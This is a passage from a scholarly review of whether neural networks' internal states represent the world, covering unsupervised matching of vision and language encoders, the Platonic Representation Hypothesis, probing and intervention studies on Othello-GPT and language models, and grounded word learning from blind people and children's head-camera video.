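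One objection is that the reference table came from outside the network. Lässig replies that the rules for decoding an image file are an arbitrary convention, whereas his method discovers a structure that is already in the network. The structure is already there, but the labels still come from outside. If someone had swapped the names of 3 and 7 in all five reference networks, the method would find the same places in the table with the same confidence, but it would label every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3.

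Lässig also acknowledges that he measured H(I|R,C), the ambiguity that remains for someone who also knows the context C, including what sort of data the network was trained on. He thinks a universal decoder might work out the context too. As evidence, he reports that a decoder could tell with 99.8 percent accuracy whether a dropout network had learned to classify digits or clothing. But that decoder only had to choose between two options, and it had learned the difference from networks whose training data Lässig knew.

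### Matching pictures to words

Lässig compared networks that had learned the same task from the same images. Matching a network trained on pictures with one trained on text is a harder problem, if neither network has been given data on which picture goes with which word.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) suggest that children might learn some words this way. They begin with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of someone who points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", which could mean the rabbit, its ears or the colour of its fur. They propose that each concept has its own pattern of similarities to other concepts, and that roughly the same pattern appears in pictures, words and sounds because all three come from the same world. For example, people tend to talk in similar ways about things that look alike.

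To test whether the patterns were distinctive enough, Roads and Love used concepts whose correct mapping between text and images they already knew. They sampled thousands of mappings with different numbers of mistakes and scored each mapping by how well it made the two sets of similarities agree. The correlation between a mapping's accuracy and its score was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but it rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Matching therefore gets easier as the vocabulary grows, whereas a learner who depends on labelled examples needs new ones for every new word.

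Some wrong mappings still scored higher than the right one. Mistakes between similar things were the hardest to rule out, since confusing two fruits lowered the score about an eighth as much as confusing a fruit with a musical instrument. Adding a third system, based on sounds, helped most when there were few concepts. The study's main weakness is that most of its image similarities came from annotated pictures, so people had already sorted their contents into concepts.

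Early attempts to match networks that had learned from the pictures themselves were less successful. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, first used known pairs of pictures and words to fit a map from a vision network's vectors to a language model's. At best, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059, for 64 percent of the kinds of thing they had held back for testing. But every algorithm they tried for finding such a map without pairs failed. The algorithms could repair a slightly spoiled version of the correct map, which suggested that they failed because the map was hard to find, not because the networks lacked shared structure.

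Li and colleagues wanted to answer a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, which is harder to dismiss than the one about the octopus. A system learns from English text and a huge collection of photographs, but nothing connects the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller thought the system could not connect the word "dogs" to the picture. Their argument fails if a system can match words to pictures by structure alone, but in 2023 nobody had managed this.

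Two years later, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, succeeded on a small scale. They averaged a vision network's vectors for each class of pictures, such as cats or aeroplanes, and a language model's vectors for descriptions of each class. Let Xᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture classes i and j, and let Y hold the similarities between the descriptions. A matching π assigns a description π(i) to each picture class i, and the best matching is the one that minimises the total mismatch

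Σ ℓ(Xᵢⱼ, Yπ(i)π(j))

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes and ℓ measures how much two similarities differ. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It is hard because changing one assignment affects its fit with all the others, and methods that settled for a nearly optimal matching often got most of the classes wrong.

With ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues could find the best matching exactly. For DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions or labels, up to 80 percent of the assignments were right on one set of pictures and 100 percent on another. These figures depended on people having sorted the pictures into classes. When the researchers had a program sort the pictures and then matched the resulting groups to names, up to 51.1 percent of the pictures were classified correctly, against 10 percent by chance. They also matched larger sets of classes, but they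 chose sets in which the two networks' similarities agreed well, which required knowing the correct pairs. Concepts such as freedom of speech, which rarely appear in pictures, would be much harder to match.

### Pooling several networks

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, published in November 2026, made matching without pairs far more reliable for ordinary photographs. Their method, ConsensusAlign, uses encoders, which are networks that turn a picture or a text into a vector. It works as follows:

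1. Run seven configurations of vision encoders on the same 41,000 or so photographs, and three text encoders on about as many captions. None of the photographs has its own caption in the set.
2. For each photograph, join the vectors from all the vision encoders and compress the result to 768 numbers. Do the same for each caption. This gives one cloud of points for the photographs and another for the captions.
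3. Find a rotation that lays one cloud over the other. The program starts with a guess based on the clouds' rough shapes and pairs photographs with captions so that their total similarity is as high as possible. It then calculates the best rotation for those pairs, and repeats both steps.
4. Work out how each encoder's own vectors relate to the pooled ones. This is easy, because all the vision encoders saw the same photographs and all the text encoders read the same captions.

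If Q takes a vision encoder's vectors into the photograph cloud, C is the rotation between the clouds, and R takes a text encoder's vectors into the caption cloud, then the map between the two encoders is

W = Q C Rᵀ

One search therefore gives maps for all 21 combinations of vision and text encoder. Yin and colleagues measured a map's error as the share of captions it ranks above a photograph's true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They counted a map as a failure if its error was above 0.05. They ran the whole procedure five times, which gave 105 results, and also tested the maps on a separate set of 1,000 photographs with 5,000 captions.

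| Method | Failures | Mean error | True caption ranked first in the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate search for each combination | 68 of 105 | 0.1457 | 6.2% |
| One search on the pooled encoders | 0 of 105 | 0.0099 | 22.0% |
| Fitting with the true pairs | 0 of 105 | 0.0036 | 36.0% |

Pooling helps because the two pooled clouds are more similar in shape than the clouds from any single vision encoder and text encoder. For one combination of encoders, the pooled search did about as well as fitting a map with 200 to 500 true pairs. Still, an error of 0.0099 among 40,504 captions means that, on average, about 400 wrong captions ranked above the right one. The method is much more reliable at finding the right general meaning than at finding the right caption.

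In Yin and colleagues' tests on medical scans and descriptions of molecules, even the pooled search did no better than chance, and the wrong maps scored higher on the program's own measure of fit than maps fitted with true pairs. A better search would not help there, because the relations themselves fit the wrong answer better.

Other recent results show how much depends on the encoders. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, from October 2026, reports that three methods that used no pairs did hardly better than chance on captioned photographs, and concludes that a handful of pairs is necessary in its setting. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) found that a text encoder trained to predict the next token could not be matched to a vision network without pairs, while one trained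 on the same texts in another way could. This may not hold for large language models. One of the three text encoders in ConsensusAlign was a large language model, though the other two, which were built to represent sentences, helped with the matching.

Balestriero and LeCun also explain why matching needs irregularity. A perfectly round cloud of points looks the same however one turns it. The points' average position and their spread in each direction are not enough to fix the rotation, so the program must rely on finer details of the cloud's shape.

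### Whether models are converging

If different networks arranged things more and more similarly as they improved, matching them would become easier. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this is happening. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision network placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the listed pictures. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision networks. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of points also rose as language models became more capable.

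Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why such scores can rise without real convergence. Many measures give unrelated networks a higher score when their vectors have more dimensions, as the vectors of larger models usually do. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper networks have more layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

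To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pictures and captions, so that any remaining agreement was accidental, and calculated the best score each time. They set a threshold τ that accidental scores rarely exceed, and converted each real score s into

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

for measures with a maximum of 1, counting anything below the threshold as zero. If shuffled pairs could easily reach 0.4, for instance, a real score of 0.5 would become only 0.17.

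After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision networks, on a standard measure, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

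A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), questioned whether the surviving agreement is only local. It compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each network. These sets also overlapped more as models improved, even after the correction, but the trend flattened as the link lengths were required to match more closely. The paper concluded that networks converge on relations at every scale, but much less on exact distances.

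Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that about 88 percent of the links shared by the two networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence is local. They also found that the correction can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best score over all layers. When they chose the layers in advance and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected global measure still changed in the same direction as models grew. It is therefore too early to call global convergence an illusion.

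Neighbour agreement also looks weaker in larger collections. Shi and colleagues found that the typical share of ten nearest neighbours that vision and language networks had in common fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of pictures grew from 256 to 16,384. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives examples in which both kinds of network find a closer match in the larger collection, but the two matches differ. The fall is partly due to scale, because the ten nearest of 16,384 pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 256. Chance agreement also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about twice the chance level to fourteen times, although the networks still shared less than 1% of their neighbours in the larger collection.

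This fits the results on matching, which requires two networks to agree well enough now, whether or not they are converging. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), the source of the method Yin and colleagues used for their separate searches, also describes the geometry shared by pictures and text as mainly coarse. Coarse agreement is enough to tell dogs from aeroplanes, but often not enough to tell one photograph of a dog from another.

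### How much of Newman's objection remains

Newman argued that, for any given pattern, any large enough collection of things has some relation that matches it. The experiments avoid this triviality because the similarity measure was chosen in advance, and a match on it can fail, as it did for medical scans. Structural theorists can now say not only that artificial relations don't count, but also that an ordinary relation like similarity rules out the great majority of possible assignments for everyday photographs.

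But the researchers had already narrowed down the candidates. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten classes of pictures to the names of the same ten classes, and Yin and colleagues took their photographs and captions from one collection. Choosing among given candidates is much easier than finding which things in the whole world a set of internal states is about.

The candidates are also states of another network, not things. When the word "dog" is matched with a vision network's vectors for photographs of dogs, the match connects the word to dogs only if those vectors are already connected to dogs. They are, because dogs stood in front of the cameras. Suppose that photographers on Twin Earth took pictures of lakes full of XYZ. The photographs would look the same as ours, so the network would produce the same vectors, and our word "water" would match them just as well. Relations can carry content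 from one system to another, but these experiments give no reason to think that relations can create content in the first place. In Lässig's experiment, the content originally came from the labels of the reference networks.

Relations are still useful to a learner who can see. If Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary could also look around, she might work out roughly what many words meant without anyone pointing at anything, because the relations among the things she saw would resemble the relations among the words. Harnad could accept this, since her own senses would ground her categories, but she would need far less teaching than his account suggests.

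A language model trained only on text is not in her position, because it has no vision network to match its states with. In these experiments the researchers did the matching, so the model never used the result. On the view that a correspondence counts only if the system uses it, the researchers' finding one gives the model's states no new content. An agent with a camera could do the matching itself and use it to find things by name. That would answer much of Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, although counting the jumping dogs in a picture, as that experiment requires, is harder than choosing a suitable caption.

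The warehouse engineer who has lost the manual could use the same technique. If C has enough connections to the robot's other states, she could identify it by comparing those connections with the ones in a robot whose states she has already labelled. She would get the same answer if the labelled robot worked in the second warehouse, where its states are about different docks.

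## Do language models use the internal structures that mirror the world?

In the matching experiments, neither network used the correspondence that the researchers found. Landau and Keren argue that to settle what a state represents, researchers must also find out what it does inside its own network and how it contributes to success and failure. This means examining a network while it works and then changing something in it.

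### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one feature from a network's internal activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the warehouse robot's network registers the time of day. She records its activations and the time on a few thousand trips, then trains a probe on most of the records. If the probe then gets the time right for the remaining trips, the activations carry that information. They probably do, because the warehouse is brighter at noon and the camera picks this up. But the robot may steer exactly the same way at any hour, in which case the probe can read the time from the activations but the network doesn't use it.

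A probe's success may also tell us more about the input than about the network. The activations can't carry more information about a feature than the input did, and a powerful probe may work the feature out for itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, which is how well a classifier can predict the feature from simple properties of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. The probe's share of the gap is

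(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one published study, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. Garg predicted them with 92 to 98 percent accuracy from short strings of text in the same conversations, so the probes' scores don't show whether the chatbot had inferred anything about its users.

Even a probe that clearly beats the floor shows only that information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should expect "are" rather than "is". If researchers erase the information that the subject is plural, leave everything else alone and find that the model now gets the verb wrong,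 the model was using that information. They can also start from a mistake, where the model chose the wrong verb and the probe reads "singular" for a plural subject. If correcting that one feature corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject.

Williams asks two questions about language models, one for each part of exploitation. The first is whether a model's processing is sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and the second is whether its success depends on those relations matching the world. The second is harder to answer because text has its own structure. If a model's states for colour words mirror the similarities among colours, they may also mirror how people use the words, since people use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar contexts. The model might succeed only because its states mirror how people use the words, and their match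 with the colours would be a side effect.

### Othello-GPT

Games make both questions easier to answer, because researchers know the exact state of the "world" after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, but a list of moves doesn't record these changes.

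Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on such lists. A program produced 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E6", one for each square that is empty at the start. The network, Othello-GPT, learned only to predict the next move. Nobody told it the rules or how the squares were arranged. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues left out every game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games.

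They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, against about 26 percent on an untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the activations.

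The interventions were more informative. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then let the network finish its calculation. Changing one disc can change which moves are legal. If A4 is empty, B4 is white and C4 is black, Black can play A4 because this traps the white disc on B4. If B4 were black, A4 would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc in another direction. When the altered board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 such errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

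The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 mistakes instead of 2.59. The network can't have learned from its training data which moves usually follow these boards.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of the doubt about the probes. They trained linear probes to say whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a square by adding one vector to the activations at each layer:

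x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation vector, d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the push. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10.

Garg later tested how much of this can be read directly from the move lists. A classifier that uses only who placed each disc, without accounting for changes of colour, gets about 80 percent of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white does worse. When the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours", the classifier gets 81 percent right and the linear probe gets 99 percent, so the activations must also reflect the changes of colour.

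Williams's first question has a clear answer for Othello-GPT. Whether a move is legal depends on several squares in a line, and changing the network's internal state for one of them changes its predicted moves in the right way. The network's success also depends on how closely its internal board matches the position in the game, though a program generated the games and there were no physical boards. The structure alone doesn't determine which square each state is about, because a board rotated 180 degrees obeys the same rules and a state for A4 would fit H5 equally well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of the game, relies on a convention that assigns each token to a square.

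### One board or many local rules

Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a minimal sense, as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's environment and guides its behaviour. They think Othello-GPT appears to have one. A stricter definition might also require the world model to respect the rules of the whole domain, or require the system to use it to plan.

Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where they could read the whole board correctly. With few squares left, almost any empty one may be legal, so the network may be using a shortcut. Yet when the researchers altered its representation of the board in late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use that representation even when it also has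 a quicker method.

In 2024, researchers who analyzed the network's internals concluded that it computes the state of the board using a large number of local rules. One neuron, for example, roughly follows the rule that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule applies only to those squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers correct. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extended this work with a method that describes what each neuron responds to as a set of explicit rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that probes can also distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones, but they have not tested by intervention whether the network uses this difference.

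A network can work out the board through local rules and still use the result, just as a shopkeeper can add up a bill with a dozen tricks, some of them unreliable, and still charge the customer the total. The case that it uses a board would be weaker if it treated the same board differently depending on how the game had reached it. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and others found in 2024 that a version trained on championship games does this. It predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when even a small share of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. It learned from about 20 million games, compared with roughly 140,000 for the championship version, and its games were more varied.

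Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave networks trained on random games a harder test. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on a few labelled games and checked how it labelled others. A network that had learned to treat games in terms of boards should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position. The transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. They concluded that a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

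Their test measures what a network easily learns next, not what it uses for the task it already performs, so it doesn't overturn the results of the interventions. But it does limit what those results show. The internal structure seems to mirror the board only about as closely as predicting legal moves requires.

The same researchers found a larger gap in physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The formula that best described its force predictions differed from Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the law behind the data.

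In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs vanish instead of changing colour. They could use a probe trained on one game to alter the network's internal board in the other nearly as well as they could with that game's own probe. The network therefore seems to represent the board in the same way for both games, even though their rules differ. When a sequence of moves was legal in both games, they could also steer the network from one set of rules to the other by changing its middle layers.

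There is less evidence of planning. Millière and Buckner report no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out possible sequences of moves on its internal board, and doing so would not have helped it predict the random games it was trained on. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on Othello. With the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Some models do look ahead in other tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one that represents a goal state in advance and uses it to shape the output that leads there.

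### Colours, places and capital cities

Researchers can't reduce the world that ordinary text describes to 64 squares, so the evidence from language models is patchier. Williams discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two arrangements matched modestly, but more closely than chance would explain. The study shows a correspondence but doesn't answer either of Williams's questions, because the researchers didn't change the activations to see what would happen.

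Gurnee and Tegmark went further in one respect by using linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2's activations. Later events lay further along a particular direction. Place names alone give some information about location, since a place whose name ends in "-ville" is more likely to be in France than in Poland. Garg accounted for 61 percent of the variation in location around the world using short strings of letters from the names. For places around the world and in the United States, the published probes accounted for 63 to 77 percent of the variation that the names left unexplained. For places within New York City, however, they did no better than the names alone. So Llama 2 carries geographical information that the spelling doesn't supply, at least on a large scale. As with the robot and the time of day, this doesn't show whether the model uses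 the information.

Chen and colleagues tested this in two other models. When they pushed a city's activations away from the values that fitted its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing them towards those values helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use the spatial information, which answers the first question and begins to answer the second. But Williams points out that the study did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the fit between the activations and word statistics. The study also scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had only been pretrained, and pretraining rewards probable text.

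The clearest evidence on the first question comes from capital cities. Merullo and colleagues found that when a language model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector to its activations. Before the addition the model is on course to output "Poland", and afterwards it outputs "Warsaw". They took this vector, o, and added it while the model was processing other countries:

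state for "China" + o → "Beijing"

state for "Somalia" + o → "Mogadishu"

The addition had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and often it only raised the right city's rank among the possible outputs. Still, where it worked, the model's processing depended on a relation between vectors, not just on individual vectors. The second question remains open, because o might connect countries with their capitals or merely connect words that tend to occur together.

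### If Poland moved its capital

Williams separates these two possibilities with an imaginary case. Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it, and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

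The choice of task therefore affects what the state behind the answer represents, even though nothing inside the model differs. If the task is to name capitals, and o has helped because it leads from countries to their capitals, then the model misrepresents Poland from the day of the move. If the task is to predict text, and o has helped because it leads from the names of countries to the words that usually follow, then the state is still correct and was never about the government of Poland.

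Williams avoids choosing a task arbitrarily by looking at what training has selected for, as the selection account does. On his view, a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text, while one tuned on people's ratings may have the task of answering truthfully. But here too, the ratings may reward whatever raters approve of rather than the truth, since raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep approving "Warsaw".

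Even if we know what task a model is performing, we can't tell from that alone which correspondence it uses. A model with only pretraining might use the real capitals to predict text. For example, to continue a story whose narrator is bad at geography, it might first identify the right capital and then give a different one. A model trained to be truthful might still rely on which words occur together, because people usually write the truth about capitals.

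Williams proposes an experiment that uses cases where facts about the world differ from patterns in text. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's internal geometry to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately to fit the most common pairs of words. If the first change improves the model's performance more than the second, its success depends on the fit with the world. Better performance would mean more probable text for a model with only pretraining, and more true answers for one trained to be truthful. None of the studies he reviews makes this comparison.

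## What does interaction add to learning from text?

If Poland moved its capital, a language model that nobody retrained would go on answering "Warsaw". An agent that could write to a Polish ministry and see where the reply came from might find out about the move for itself. People often put this advantage down to embodiment or interaction as a whole, but it depends on three things that a system can have separately:

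- Sensory input, which is all that a security camera has.
- The ability to act. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches on the furnace, but it will be no better at this in ten years' time.
- Learning from the results of action, as the warehouse robot does if a wasted trip to a forklift makes C more selective.

Adding any of these to a system that has learned from text could change what its states are about, give it richer knowledge of things its states are already about, or merely improve its performance at some task. Experiments measure performance, so conclusions about content or knowledge need further argument.

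### Sights, smells and movements

Someone could read a great deal about flowers without ever smelling or picking one. To find out what such a reader would miss, Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words that more than 4,000 people had already rated (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, 2025). Seven of the ratings were general, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each of several senses, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

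Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The models did as well as people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general ratings, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on pictures too. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings that correlate with people's ratings of vision. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. This suggests that training on pictures helped, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate its effect, because the companies reveal little about how they train their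 models. Their own figures also give a reason to doubt it. GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste and GPT-4 only 0.05, an improvement that pictures can hardly explain, because people's ratings of taste are unrelated to their ratings of vision.

A model that underestimates how much people use their hands with flowers could still have states about flowers, so the study shows at most a difference in richness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement either because people seldom write about how they move or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. If the first explanation is right, more text or better use of it would narrow the gap. The four models are now several generations old, so the gap may already be smaller.

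### What people born blind know about appearance

Studies of people blind from birth avoid one difficulty of studying language models, because nobody doubts that blind people understand what they say. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. Blind adults know which colours resemble each other and judge that two strawberries are more likely than two cars to be the same colour.

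In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues investigated how blind people learn such things. They asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, in which having many colours would help one object do its job (a book of fairy tales) but not the other (an instruction manual). The table gives the correlations between the groups' estimates, first for all the objects and then for the difference between the two objects in a pair. The first column averages individual participants' correlations, and the second compares group averages.

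| Comparison | All objects | Difference within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The blind participants' estimates closely matched a separate group's ratings of how useful many colours would be to each object. One blind participant explained that fairy tales are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. She can work out how many colours such books have from what she knows about books and children, without needing to be told. Sighted people more often mentioned books they owned. GPT-4 had never seen a manual, but it explained its estimate for manuals with a sentence that began "Most I've seen".

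Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues include GPT-4 among the models that had learned from images. The two teams may have used different versions, but the disagreement is another reason not to attribute GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to learning from images.

Blind people's knowledge of appearance has gaps. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 blind people with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. According to a later account in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted people judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In an earlier study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables,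 but they did not use colour when sorting them.

The gaps between blind and sighted people are smaller for things that people handle. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that when blind people had to convey words by silent gestures, they produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't pick up, but the two groups did not differ for objects that people do pick up. Handling an object, such as a banana, seems to supply much of what seeing it would.

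Someone who doesn't know that bears are larger than cows can still think about bears, so these are differences in how rich a person's understanding is, not in what it is about. The case of blind people counts against the idea that a person must see a thing, or its colour, before her words can be about it. But blind people hear, touch and move about, and they learned to talk among people who could do all this too. Their case therefore can't show that a system with no senses could learn what its first words mean, which Harnad denies.

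### Learning words from a child's camera

Another way to study sensory input is to give a network what a young child sees and hears. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 60 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The network had a vector for each word and each image. Training moved a word's vector closer to an image's vector if the two occurred together, and moved other pairs apart. The network learned to match words with pictures, including photographs unrelated to the child's home. Vong and Lake repeated the work in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), using seven times as much data, from three children aged 6 to 32 months. The method worked again, though its accuracy varied between children.

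In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They paired every utterance with the video frame closest to its midpoint and trained a network's word vectors to match the frames. They then tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four photographs. It chose the right photograph 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

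That score came from a network whose visual part had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures. When the visual part learned only from the children's video, the network's score was far lower, though still above chance. A child's experience therefore contains enough information to learn many names if the learner can already see well. Children may get this ability partly from evolution and partly from looking around before they know any words.

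Most of what people said to children did not help the network learn names. A program judged that the speaker was referring to something visible in only about 10 percent of the pairs. When Frank and colleagues trained the network on those pairs alone, its score rose to 88.8 percent. The network thus learned names mainly from moments when people talked about what was in front of the child. It could not create such moments, whereas a child can by pointing at something or holding it up.

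Children also learn at a different pace from the network. At one year old they recognise few of the words in the test, despite having had more hours of experience than the network. In their second year they learn very fast, whereas the network improved much more gradually. Frank and colleagues conclude that linking words to sights does not by itself produce this acceleration. Better memory, attention or understanding of other people might produce it.

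The test only requires choosing the right picture, so the score measures labelling performance. Frank and colleagues also made a comparison that is more informative about knowledge. They trained a second model on only the words of the utterances and compared both models with adults' judgements of how closely nouns are related. The correlation was up to 0.45 for the words-only model and 0.31 for the model with images. The model with images still matched people's judgements to some extent after the researchers removed whatever the words-only model could account for. Speech therefore captured more of what people know about these words than the images did, but the images also provided some information that the speech did not.

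Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably doubt that the images changed the content of the network's states, since matching was the only standard of success in its training, as it was in CLIP's.

### How a network links a word to a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tracked such links as they formed. They used transcripts of conversations with children that include notes on what was happening. Each word had one code number in the notes and another in speech, so the network started with no connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

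After training, Wu and colleagues gave the network a note that the child had asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". They measured how surprising the network found the spoken word "book" as the next word, using the negative logarithm of its probability. Then they changed the book in the note to a toy and measured again. The difference between the two measurements is the gain:

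G = log [P("book" | a book in the scene) / P("book" | a toy in the scene)]

Averaged over many contexts, 100 nouns and all the mismatched alternatives, G grew steadily during training. Early on, words whose two versions had often occurred together showed the largest gains, but this relationship weakened while G kept rising. The network must therefore have learned more than which pairs were common.

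The network made these links mostly in its middle layers, where certain attention heads carried information from the note to the position where the network predicts the next word. After 20,000 steps of training, switching off these heads raised the average surprisal of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the word's probability. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it (4.76). An LSTM, an older type of network that has to compress everything it has read into a running summary, hardly learned the links from the same data. The network therefore needs a way to look back at the scene as well as the right input.

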